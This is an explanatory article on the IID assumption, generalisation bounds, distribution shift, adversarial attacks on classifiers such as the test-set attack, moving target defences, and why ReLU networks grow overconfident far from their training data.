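# The IID assumption in machine learning and how adversarial inputs exploit distribution shift

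## What does the IID assumption require, and what does it guarantee?

The IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption in machine learning is that all the examples a model is trained on, and all those it receives afterwards, are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Much of the theory of why learning from data works depends on this assumption, as does the usual practice of testing a model on examples its developers set aside before training. Nothing ensures that the assumption still holds once the model is in use. The world changes, people use the model for tasks its developers did not have in mind, and sometimes a person chooses an input precisely because it will make the model fail. Researchers call this last kind of input adversarial, and the model often assigns a very high probability to the wrong answer it gives.

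### A classifier and its confidence

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as cat, dog or truck. The computer represents the image as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, with three colour values per pixel. The model, nowadays usually a neural network, performs a long series of calculations on these numbers and produces one raw score per label, called a logit. For one image, the logits might be 3 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck.

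Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included, so a last step called the softmax turns them into probabilities. With K classes and z_j as the logit of class j, the probability of class j is

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

For the image above, the three exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives 86.7% for cat, 11.7% for dog and 1.6% for truck. The classifier returns "cat", and its confidence, meaning the largest class probability, is 86.7%. Because of the exponentials, confidence rises quickly as the logits spread apart. Multiplying all three logits by four raises it to 99.97% without changing the label or the ranking. The formula does not guarantee that the classifier is right on 86.7% of the images to which it gives that confidence.

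### Two requirements in one

Training examples, each an input x with its correct label y, come from the training distribution P, and the inputs met in use come from the test distribution Q. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the usual definition of IID, which is that all examples in the training and test sets are drawn independently of each other and from the same distribution. Either of these two requirements can fail without the other.

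"Identically distributed" means that each example comes from the same P, so that Q = P. Ten rolls of one die meet this requirement even if the die is loaded. Rolling ten dice once each, some loaded and some fair, does not meet it, even though the rolls are independent. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a case where the requirement fails, in which a shop's recommendation model works all winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas.

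"Independent" means that knowing some of the examples gives no information about the others beyond what P already gives. Formally, the probability of the whole sample is the product of the probabilities of its members. Cards dealt from a deck without replacement are identically distributed but not independent. Each card, taken by itself, has a 4 in 52 chance of being a king, but once four kings are on the table, no later card can be a king. Such a sequence is still exchangeable, which means its order carries no information, and this weaker property is enough for some purposes. In image datasets, the usual cause of dependence is near-duplicates. If a phone takes ten pictures of one cat in two seconds and a model mislabels the first, it will probably mislabel the other nine.

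The theory relies heavily on the IID assumption because it assumes little else. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets out the standard framework, in which P may be any distribution and the learner knows nothing about it beyond what it can infer from the sample.

### From measured error to true error

What a developer wants to know is the true error of a model: the probability that it gives the wrong label to a fresh example from P. Nobody can compute this, since nobody knows P. The average over the examples at hand is easy to compute, and the obvious way to learn is to choose, from some set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This is empirical risk minimisation. (The loss is a number for how bad an answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise; neural networks usually train on a smoother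 one, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which for the cat above is 0.14.)

Low training loss alone does not guarantee low error on new data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a visitor to an island who must predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. Half of the papayas are. One candidate rule predicts the recorded verdict for any papaya that exactly matches one already tasted, and "not tasty" for every other papaya. This rule has zero training error but a true error of one half, because a new papaya practically never matches an old one exactly.

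So it is best to start with a model that nobody chose by looking at the data used to measure it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* gives this as the reason why a held-out test set works: the classifier is fixed, and does not depend on the test sample. For such a model, and n test examples that satisfy the IID assumption, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error and the true error differ by at most

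√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Suppose a model errs on 2% of 10,000 test images, and take δ = 0.05. Then ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136. The margin is ±1.36 percentage points, so with 95% confidence the true error lies between 0.64% and 3.36%. The 95% means that if developers repeatedly drew new test sets of this size, on average at most one in twenty would give a measured error that differs from the true error by more than the margin. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

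That margin is conservative because it must hold for any true error rate. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* compares it with the normal approximation, in which the spread of the measured error depends on the true error rate and is widest when the model is wrong half the time. At an error rate near 2%, two standard deviations are only about ±0.28 points. Hoeffding's bound holds for a test set of any size, but the normal approximation becomes exact only as the size approaches infinity.

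Suppose the developers now choose among k models by their scores on the same examples. The bound for one fixed model no longer applies to the winner. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains that the choice depends on all the examples at once, so the winner's losses on them are no longer independent of one another. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the selection to picking an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

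The remedy is to demand that the bound hold for all k models at the same time. Allow each model a failure probability of δ/k. The chance that at least one of them fails is then no more than the sum, which is δ, and the margin becomes

√(ln(2k/δ) / 2n),

the form in which lecture notes from the University of Washington give it for losses between 0 and 1. Choice turns out to be cheap, since k enters only through its logarithm. For the 10,000 images, choosing among 1,000 models widens the margin from 1.36 to 2.30 points, and choosing among a million widens it to 2.96. This covers picking a winner from a list drawn up in advance. It does not cover developers who look at the test results and design the next model in response, because the list then depends on the test set.

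For a modern network, the candidates are all the possible settings of its parameters, so many that even the logarithm of their number is too large for the bound to be useful. Sutherland considers a network that takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits, so that k is 2 to the power of 800 million. Under this argument, guaranteeing at least a 50% chance that training finds a model within 20 percentage points of the best one available requires about 28 billion examples. Neural networks generalise well from far fewer. The argument greatly overcounts the candidates because it treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter as unrelated. Tighter theories exist, but in practice developers measure a network's accuracy on a held-out test set and apply the simple bound for a fixed model. The result holds in deployment only if the inputs there come from the same distribution as the test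 set.

### Where the proof uses each requirement

The proof of Hoeffding's bound uses the two parts of the IID assumption at different steps. Let Z_i be 1 if the model errs on test example i and 0 otherwise, so that the measured error is the average of the Z_i. Because the examples are identically distributed, all drawn from P, each Z_i has the true error as its expected value, and so does the measured error. This step does not require independence.

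The second part shows that the measured error is rarely far from its expected value. Let D be the measured error minus the true error. For any positive λ, the chance that D reaches t is at most exp(−λt) times the expected value of exp(λD), by Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity reaches a given positive level with probability at most its mean divided by that level). Since D is an average over n examples, exp(λD) is a product of n factors, one per example. Because the examples are independent, the expected value of this product equals the product of the expected values, which is not true in general. Each of the n expected values is at most exp(λ²/8n²), because each Z_i lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying them gives exp(−λt + λ²/8n) as the bound on the chance that D reaches t. This is smallest at λ = 4nt, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument applies to errors in the other direction,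 so the chance of an error of at least t in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

Independence and identical distribution guarantee different things, as breaking one at a time shows. Suppose the 10,000 test images are 100 independent photographs, each copied 100 times. The expected measured error is still the true error, but the average fluctuates as it would for a sample of 100, so the correct margin is ±13.6 points instead of ±1.36. Suppose instead that the 10,000 images are independent but come from some other distribution. The measured error is then just as stable, but it estimates the error on that distribution instead of the intended one. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* covers an intermediate case, in which each of n training examples is drawn independently from its own distribution. The probability that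 any of k models fits all n examples perfectly, yet has an error rate above t on the average of those distributions, is at most k·exp(−tn). This is still a guarantee, but it applies to the mixture of distributions that produced the sample.

### What the bound does not cover

The bound applies only to the average error over P. A model with a true error of 2% may fail on every photograph of a black cat at night, provided that such photographs make up no more than 2% of P. The bound can't tell us whether the classifier is right about a particular image. It also doesn't take into account the softmax confidence of 86.7%, since an error made with 99% confidence counts the same as one made with 40%.

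The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the support of P, which is the set of inputs that P can produce. There are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits, and photographs of cats, dogs and trucks are a tiny fraction of them. A model with an excellent test score could give any answers on images outside the support. Changing those answers would not affect its true error or its score on any test set drawn from P, so no amount of testing on P can distinguish the original model from the changed one.

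Less exotic inputs can also cause trouble. Goodfellow points out that benchmark images tend to be clean, typical views, while phone users take stranger ones. He photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a vision model that was state of the art in 2018 returned a single tag, "material".

Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Textbooks distinguish three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but the members of each class look the same as before, as when a disease spreads without its symptoms changing. In concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes, as when a fizzy drink is called "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another.

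A high test score can hide covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives a firsthand example of a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was harder to get than blood from patients, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. A held-out test set from the same collection would have confirmed that accuracy, and Hoeffding's margin around it would have been correct, but only for a population of sick older men and healthy students.

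Developers can correct for some shifts. Under covariate shift, if they have unlabelled inputs from Q, they can weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training, so that training minimises an estimate of the error under Q. This works only inside the support of P, because where P(x) is zero there are no training examples to weight. Label shift has a similar correction, provided that Q contains no new classes. With no restriction on how Q relates to P, correction is impossible in principle. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a world in which the pictures stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, a change that nobody could detect from unlabelled pictures. Each correction therefore needs its own assumption, weaker than Q = P, and someone who picks inputs to cause errors has no reason to satisfy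 it.

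## How does a shift chosen by an attacker differ from an accidental one?

Models often lose accuracy when their inputs change, even if nobody is trying to fool them. Gilmer's *The Robustness Problem* gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 99% on inputs from P to 63% on inputs from a different distribution. It also reports that InceptionV3, an image classifier from 2015, mislabels 55% of the photographs in ImageNet-C, a benchmark that adds artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. ResNet-50, another network from 2015, mislabels 24% of the uncorrupted photographs. Researchers soon improved on the ImageNet-C results by training on more varied distortions, but such training can also reduce accuracy. According to Gilmer, a model trained on noise that imitated fog became worse at recognising images with fog.

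An attacker can push the error to 100%, even on a model that does very well on its test set. Working out how much damage any shift can do helps explain why.

### What the size of a shift allows

Suppose the model is fixed and each input has the same correct label under P and Q. Let E be the set of inputs the model gets wrong. The model's error under P is P(E), the probability that an input from P lies in E, and its error under Q is Q(E). A shift can therefore raise the error only by putting more probability on E.

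One way to measure the difference between P and Q is the total variation distance. For every possible set of inputs, compare the probability that P gives to the set with the probability that Q gives to it. The distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no inputs in common. Since E is one of the sets in the comparison, the gap on E cannot be larger than this, and so

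Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

The second bound uses a ratio instead of a difference. Suppose Q is never more than w times as dense as P, meaning that no input is more than w times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up over all the inputs in E gives

Q(E) ≤ w · P(E).

A classifier with 2% error under P therefore has at most 7% error under any Q within a total variation distance of 0.05, and at most 6% error if w is 3.

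Suppose an attacker draws only from the 2% of P that the classifier gets wrong, keeping the proportions in which P produces those inputs. Each of them becomes 50 times as likely as it was under P, so w is 50. The set E has probability 1 under Q and 0.02 under P, so the distance is 0.98. The first bound gives 0.02 + 0.98 and the second gives 50 × 0.02. Both equal 100%, which is the actual error. The bounds are also exact if the attacker supplies only a tenth of the inputs and the rest still come from P. The distance is then 0.098, w is 5.9, and the error is 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%.

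An accidental shift can be just as large and do no harm. Suppose P consists of photographs from fifty towns, each supplying 2% of the total, and the company that built the classifier sells it in only one of them. Again w is 50 and the distance is 0.98, so the bounds allow 100% error. But the error rates in the fifty towns must average 2%, so the error reaches 100% only if all the classifier's mistakes come from that one town. The attacker's shift is worse, though no larger, because the attacker picks Q by looking at where the model fails.

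Given the error before and after an accidental shift, the same inequalities also give a minimum size for the shift. In Gilmer's first example, the error rises from 1% to 37%. If the correct labels did not change, the distance between the two distributions must be at least 0.36, and some inputs must be at least 37 times as likely under Q as under P. If Q produces inputs that P cannot, no finite w exists, and the second bound does not limit the error.

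### Estimating the damage in advance

In practice, nobody knows P or Q, and developers have only samples from them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what a developer can conclude from such samples. Their setting is domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one distribution has to work on another, such as a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user. They point out that total variation distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples when the distributions are arbitrary, and that it counts differences on sets of inputs that are irrelevant to any error the model could make.

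Their own bound, for a classifier with two classes, uses a narrower measure. Take any two models from the set of candidates that training chooses from, and ask how often they disagree under P and how often under Q. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of candidates. The bound is

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½d + λ,

where λ is the lowest sum of error under P and error under Q that any single candidate achieves.

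To prove this, let h be the trained model and h* the candidate that achieves this lowest sum. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so the error of h under Q is at most the error of h* under Q plus their rate of disagreement under Q. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement under P plus ½d. Whenever they disagree under P, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement under P is at most the sum of their errors under P. The error of h under Q is therefore at most its error under P plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* under P and Q.

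Developers can measure the first term on an ordinary held-out test set. They can estimate the second from unlabelled inputs by training another classifier to tell inputs from P apart from inputs from Q. The better this classifier does, the larger the estimated divergence. The estimate's margin for sampling error can be very wide because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidates are. With a VC dimension of one million, getting the margin below 0.1 takes more than 80 billion unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

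λ is the only term that nobody can measure without labels from Q, since it includes an error rate under Q. In the earlier example where cats and dogs swap labels, the divergence is zero because the pictures have not changed. But a candidate with an error of 2% under P has an error of 98% under Q, and the two errors add up to 1 for every other candidate too. So λ is 1 and the bound is useless. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the normal case in domain adaptation, which is reasonable for a new user's email, since people mostly agree on what spam is.

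Other versions of the bound contain total variation distance directly. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) compares the trained model with the best candidate under Q. This comparison requires switching between the two distributions twice, so the bound includes twice the distance and twice the average difference between the two labelling rules.

All of these results treat Q as fixed, and a developer needs a sample from Q to estimate d. With an attacker, the outcome depends on who moves first. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs. If the attacker has to commit to such a procedure first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. Goodfellow says in his 2018 lecture that the defender usually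 wins in this case. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt the inputs to the finished model. Retraining then changes Q too, so samples of the old attack no longer represent the new one.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) calls this problem a violation of the stationarity assumption, its term for the requirement that Q = P. It describes the arms race that follows when defenders only react to attacks. A spam filter learns that "cheap" is a suspicious word, spammers write "che4p", the filter's designers retrain it on the new messages, and the spammers switch to another spelling. Biggio and colleagues recommend that designers simulate likely attacks before they release a filter. This makes the next attack harder to find, but it does not cover attacks the designers did not anticipate.

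### Repeating one mistake

Stationarity corresponds to "identically" in the IID assumption, but an attacker can also violate "independent". Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that research on adversarial inputs had concentrated almost entirely on violations of "identically". In most of that work, the attacker slightly altered inputs that were still drawn independently from P. A real attacker can search for one input that causes a mistake and send it repeatedly.

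The usual measure of robustness leaves this out. Researchers take labelled test images, look for the most harmful change to each one within the perturbation budget ε, and count how many they can turn into errors. (How they search for these changes is a subject of its own.) Written as a formula, the error is

average over (x, y) from P of [ maximum over changes η of size at most ε of 1{f(x + η) ≠ y} ],

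where f(x + η) is the model's label for the altered image and the last factor is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this number. It takes the worst case over changes but only an average over starting images.

Researchers use the average for a practical reason. To tell whether a model got an altered image wrong, they need the correct label, and asking people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the altered image can keep the original's label. Researchers therefore start from the labeled images in the test set, which come from P.

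Suppose a model withstands every allowed change on 70% of the test images. An attacker given a random image succeeds 30% of the time, but one who can choose the image succeeds every time by picking from the vulnerable 30%. If the error measure also took the maximum over starting images, any model with a single vulnerable image would have an error of 100%.

Attackers can choose their input more freely in some situations than in others. Gilmer and colleagues note that someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that particular match past the copyright filter, whereas a spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. Goodfellow compares two cases. In the first, an intruder wears specially patterned glasses to fool the face recognition system at a guarded entrance. Every failed attempt may end in arrest, so the average success rate matters most, and a low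 one deters the intruder. If the system is on sale, however, the intruder can buy a copy and practise at home, which removes much of the deterrent. In the second, a propagandist wants to get a fake photograph past a detector that is 99% accurate. The propagandist can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones pass, and spread one of those. Almost any damaging image will do, and passing the detector makes it more credible than it would have been if there were no detector.

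### The arithmetic of the test-set attack

In the simplest attack of this kind, the test-set attack, the attacker sends unaltered inputs from P until the model makes a mistake, then repeats that input. If the model's error rate is r, the search takes 1/r attempts on average. Goodfellow gives the example of a classifier with r = 0.02 and an attacker who may send 10,000 images. The first mistake comes on the 50th attempt on average, and every later image repeats it, so the expected total is 9,951 errors in 10,000, or 99.51%.

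People search for inputs that fool a model without any knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Crude changes to the input can shorten the search further. Gilmer and colleagues drew a straight line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and showed them to a model trained to resist small perturbations. The median number of attempts before it made an error was 6.

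How accurate would a model have to be to withstand the test-set attack? Goodfellow approximates the attacker's error rate as (m − 1/r)/m. For 10,000 images, this formula gives 5% when r is about 10⁻⁴, and he doubts that such a low error rate is even possible on many tasks, since some inputs are ambiguous. The exact requirement is stricter, by a calculation that is not in his paper. After t attempts, the attacker has found a mistake with probability 1 − (1 − r)^t, and attempt t is an error in exactly that case. Averaging this over all attempts from 1 to m gives an expected error rate of

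1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m)/(rm).

For r = 0.02 this also gives 99.51%. For r = 10⁻⁴ it gives about 37%. The approximation fails there because it replaces a random search time with its average. Some attackers succeed early and have thousands of attempts left, while others find nothing in 10,000 attempts. The approximation counts those failed searches as negative numbers of errors, which cancel out the early successes. To hold the attacker to 5%, r must be about 10⁻⁵, ten times lower than Goodfellow's figure. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence requires about 300,000 fresh test images with no errors.

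The attack is weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Goodfellow's rough rule is to divide r by the number of classes. With ten classes, the search takes 500 attempts instead of 50, and the attacker still succeeds on about 95% of the 10,000 images. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is in effect a class, blind search for a particular sentence is hopeless.

The test-set attack, which Goodfellow presents as a violation of independence, also violates the assumption that inputs are identically distributed. Dependence alone would not raise the expected error. As with the copied photographs in the earlier example, one image picked at random from P and sent 10,000 times would still give an expected error of 2%. The attacker raises the error by looking at the model's answers and repeating only an image the model got wrong. Each image sent after the search is,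 taken by itself, a draw from the 2% of P that the model gets wrong, the same Q that made both bounds reach 100%. The attack is special because it requires only the model's answers, not a new kind of image or any insight into the model.

### Lower error or a changing model

Gilmer and colleagues and Goodfellow draw opposite conclusions from this attack, although Goodfellow co-wrote the earlier paper and had to put his dissent in a separate subsection. Gilmer and colleagues recommend reducing ordinary test error and, more broadly, the share of possible inputs on which the model errs. Many published defences against small perturbations raise the ordinary error rate, which makes the test-set attack easier. A developer who adopts one should therefore have a reason to expect attackers who restrict themselves to small perturbations.

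In his dissent, Goodfellow replies that the volume of errors seldom matters for security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find errors easily, reproduce them reliably, and transfer them from one model to another. One standard attack computes a single altered version of each image. Together, these altered images have zero volume in the input space, yet most undefended models misclassify them. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. For one defended ImageNet model, the added robustness made up for the lost ordinary accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. That figure is based on one particular attack and would change with a stronger one.

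Goodfellow's argument is stronger when the attacker has unlimited attempts. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% lowers the attacker's success rate over 10,000 images only from 99.51% to 99.01%. The argument from Gilmer and colleagues is stronger when attempts are limited. They give the example of a social network that might ban a user after the first attempt to upload a forbidden image. The attacker's chance of success then equals the error rate, so halving the error rate halves that chance. With 20 attempts, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of finding at least one mistake from 33% to 18%.

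Goodfellow argues that no fixed model is an adequate defense against attackers who can keep trying. Randomizing the model's answers doesn't solve the problem. If the correct class is not the most likely answer for some input, the model gets that input wrong at least half the time, and the attacker needs only a few more attempts to identify it. Letting the model abstain on some inputs lowers this error rate, but the argument holds for any rate above zero. He proposes that the model keep changing after its release, so that an input that caused an error once may not cause one again.

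In Goodfellow's deliberately primitive example, the memorisation defence, the model stores every input it receives and abstains whenever one comes back. The test-set attacker can then use each mistake only once, so the error rate is at most r, which no fixed model can achieve against this attack. However, the defence also refuses some honest users. If a legitimate email goes to two people and both of their mail programs query the filter, the second gets no answer. An attacker can get round the defence by adding a little noise to each copy, and if the model starts refusing near-copies too, it will turn away more honest users. An attacker with a private copy of the model can also collect 10,000 different mistakes beforehand, which takes about 500,000 images at an error rate of 2%, and send each of them once, which brings the error rate back to 100%. Goodfellow says the defence is impractical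 and offers it only to show that a changing model can do something a fixed one cannot.

A more serious version would change the model's decisions themselves, unpredictably enough that even an attacker who once had a full copy would soon be working from an outdated one. But every update would produce a different model, which the guarantee from the old test would not cover. Goodfellow acknowledges that training updates often ruin a model, and that nobody can verify in advance that a training procedure will keep producing good ones. He expects a changing model to also need other measures, such as abstaining, requesting correct labels when something looks suspicious, and limiting how many queries each user can send.

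Other researchers have pursued the same idea, which computer security calls moving target defence. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticises an earlier scheme that picked one of a few known models at random for each input, because an attacker might find a single image that fools them all. It proposes generating a set of models on the device instead. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a pool of models that is replaced after a fixed number of queries by a new pool prepared in advance. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses periodically updated pools to detect falsified measurements in electricity networks.

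The formula for the test-set attack can be used to estimate how often such a pool would have to change, if m now stands for the number of queries between replacements. If the models have an error rate of 2% and are replaced after every 1,000 queries, the attacker still gets errors on 95% of queries. That share falls to 57% with replacement after every 100 queries, and to about 10% with replacement after every 10. Even these figures assume that an input which fooled the old pool is no more likely than any other to fool the new one. In practice, models trained for the same task often share mistakes, which is why *Morphence-2.0* is designed to make its models differ from one another.

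A second line of work adjusts the model while it is answering. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) introduced dent, which updates both the model and the input for each batch of test inputs without changing the original training, and reported encouraging gains in robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested a representative selection of such defences on image classification and found that none significantly improved on fixed defences. The adaptive defences also required more computation for each answer, and some weakened the model they were supposed to protect. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising. Their tests measured robustness to perturbations, so they do not show whether a changing model can stop an attacker from reusing a mistake.

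## Why does a model stay confident on inputs unlike its training data?

Nothing ensures that a neural network trained in the usual way becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The softmax only compares the known classes with one another, and training measures the loss only on examples from P. If confidence did drop on unfamiliar inputs, they would do less harm, because the system could pass them to a person.

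### Comparing classes without measuring familiarity

The softmax divides a total probability of 100% among the model's classes, with no share for "none of these". A classifier for cats, dogs and trucks must give at least one of them a probability of a third or more, even if the photograph shows a teapot.

The softmax output also doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. In the earlier example, logits of 3, 1 and −1 gave "cat" a probability of 86.7%. Logits of −97, −99 and −101 give the same probability, because subtracting 100 from every logit divides every exponential by the same number, which cancels out. Even if a network produced very low logits for every image unlike its training images, its confidence could still be high.

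Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, set out what a fuller calculation would include. Let q be the probability that the input came from P, and assume that for any other input all K classes are equally likely. The probability of a class is then

q · (its softmax probability) + (1 − q) · 1/K.

An ordinary classifier in effect sets q to 1. Suppose there are ten classes and the softmax gives one of them 99%. If q is only 1%, the formula gives that class 0.01 × 99% + 0.99 × 10%, or 10.9%. Calculating q requires an estimate of how likely P is to produce such an input, compared with other sources, but a classifier learns only how to tell the classes apart.

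The training loss, like the test score, does not depend on a network's answers outside the support of P. Two networks that give the same answers on photographs therefore have the same loss, even if one assigns television static a probability of one third for each class and the other labels it "cat" with 99.99% confidence. A network's output on static is a by-product of the weights that worked on photographs.

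Once a network labels its training photographs correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between logits, which makes it more confident. If the cat image really shows a cat, for example, multiplying its three logits by four cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.0003. Developers often restrain this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but the penalty gives the network no information about which inputs are unfamiliar.

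### Why ReLU networks become more confident with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of networks, those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), makes extremely confident predictions on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

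Each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every step from input to logits consists of weighted sums and constants, so the logit of class k is an affine function of the input, v_k · x + a_k, where the vector v_k and the number a_k depend on the pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and the number of regions is finite because the number of units is. The same description fits networks with convolutional layers, residual connections, and max or average pooling.

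Multiplying an input x by a growing positive number α moves it along a straight ray away from the origin, which for images is the all-black picture. The theorem's only condition is that no two classes have the same vector v in any region. If it holds, then for almost every x (all but a set of zero volume), the confidence at αx approaches 100% as α grows without limit. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless its output is constant.

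The proof follows the ray outwards. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region cannot come back to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. Because the vectors all differ, a single class has the largest value of v_k · x for almost every x. Call this class m. Its lead over another class j is

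α(v_m − v_j) · x + (a_m − a_j),

which grows without limit as α does. The softmax probability of m is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes. All these exponentials shrink to zero, so the probability approaches 1.

With two classes and a lead of 3α, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−3α)). It is 95.3% at α = 1, 99.75% at α = 2 and 99.99% at α = 3. The input at α = 3 is further out along the same ray but contains no better evidence for the winning class.

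A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With T = 10, the lead becomes 0.3α and the confidence at α = 3 falls from 99.99% to 71.1%. But the confidence still reaches 99.99% at α = 30, and an ordinary input at α = 1 now gets only 57.4%. Raising the temperature makes overconfidence start at a larger α, but the confidence still approaches 100% as α grows.

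Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold fails because a model can be more confident on an unfamiliar input than on a familiar one. If the familiar input is at α = 1, a 99% threshold rejects it and accepts the unfamiliar one at α = 3. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because it rejects even more of the familiar inputs.

### A classifier whose confidence does fall

Hein and colleagues contrast this with an older type of model, the radial basis function (RBF) network. It computes the logit of class k from the distances between the input and the training examples x_1, …, x_N:

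f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Each term is a bump centred on one training example, with a weight w_kl for each class, and a larger γ makes the bumps narrower. Far from all the training examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K.

The paper also calculates how far away is far enough. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all training examples, and let A be the largest of these sums. If

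r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kt)),

then every class probability is within t of 1/K. For example, with ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and t = 0.01, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once r exceeds 2.64.

This network uses the same softmax and loss as a ReLU network and also trains only on examples from P. Its confidence falls far from the data because its logits flatten out there instead of growing. Overconfidence far from the data therefore results from combining the usual training with a particular architecture, and is not inherent to classification.

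The theorem also doesn't apply to some newer architectures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, normally use this technique or a close relative. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, may not help, because it keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not necessarily elsewhere. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, confidence is about 99.99% when one logit exceeds the other by 9.

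### Evidence from images

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying an image that contains a fully bright pixel by any α above 1 takes it outside the valid range. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a network is overconfident on valid images.

Hein and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (street photographs of house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object). They measured each network's average confidence on its own test images, on images from unrelated datasets, and on blurred random noise. They also searched for the version of each noise image that gave the highest confidence, changing pixel values by at most 0.3. The table gives the results for normally trained networks.

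| Trained on | Own test images | Unrelated datasets | Blurred noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% | 100% |

An even spread over the classes would give 10% in the first three rows and 1% in the last. Confidence is lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but how well it separates them depends on the datasets. A threshold that accepts 95% of MNIST digits accepts only 0.3% of greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, but one that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78.3% of house numbers. Confidence no longer separates them when someone searches for noise that the model classifies with high confidence. The noise images altered in this way still looked nothing like the training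 data.

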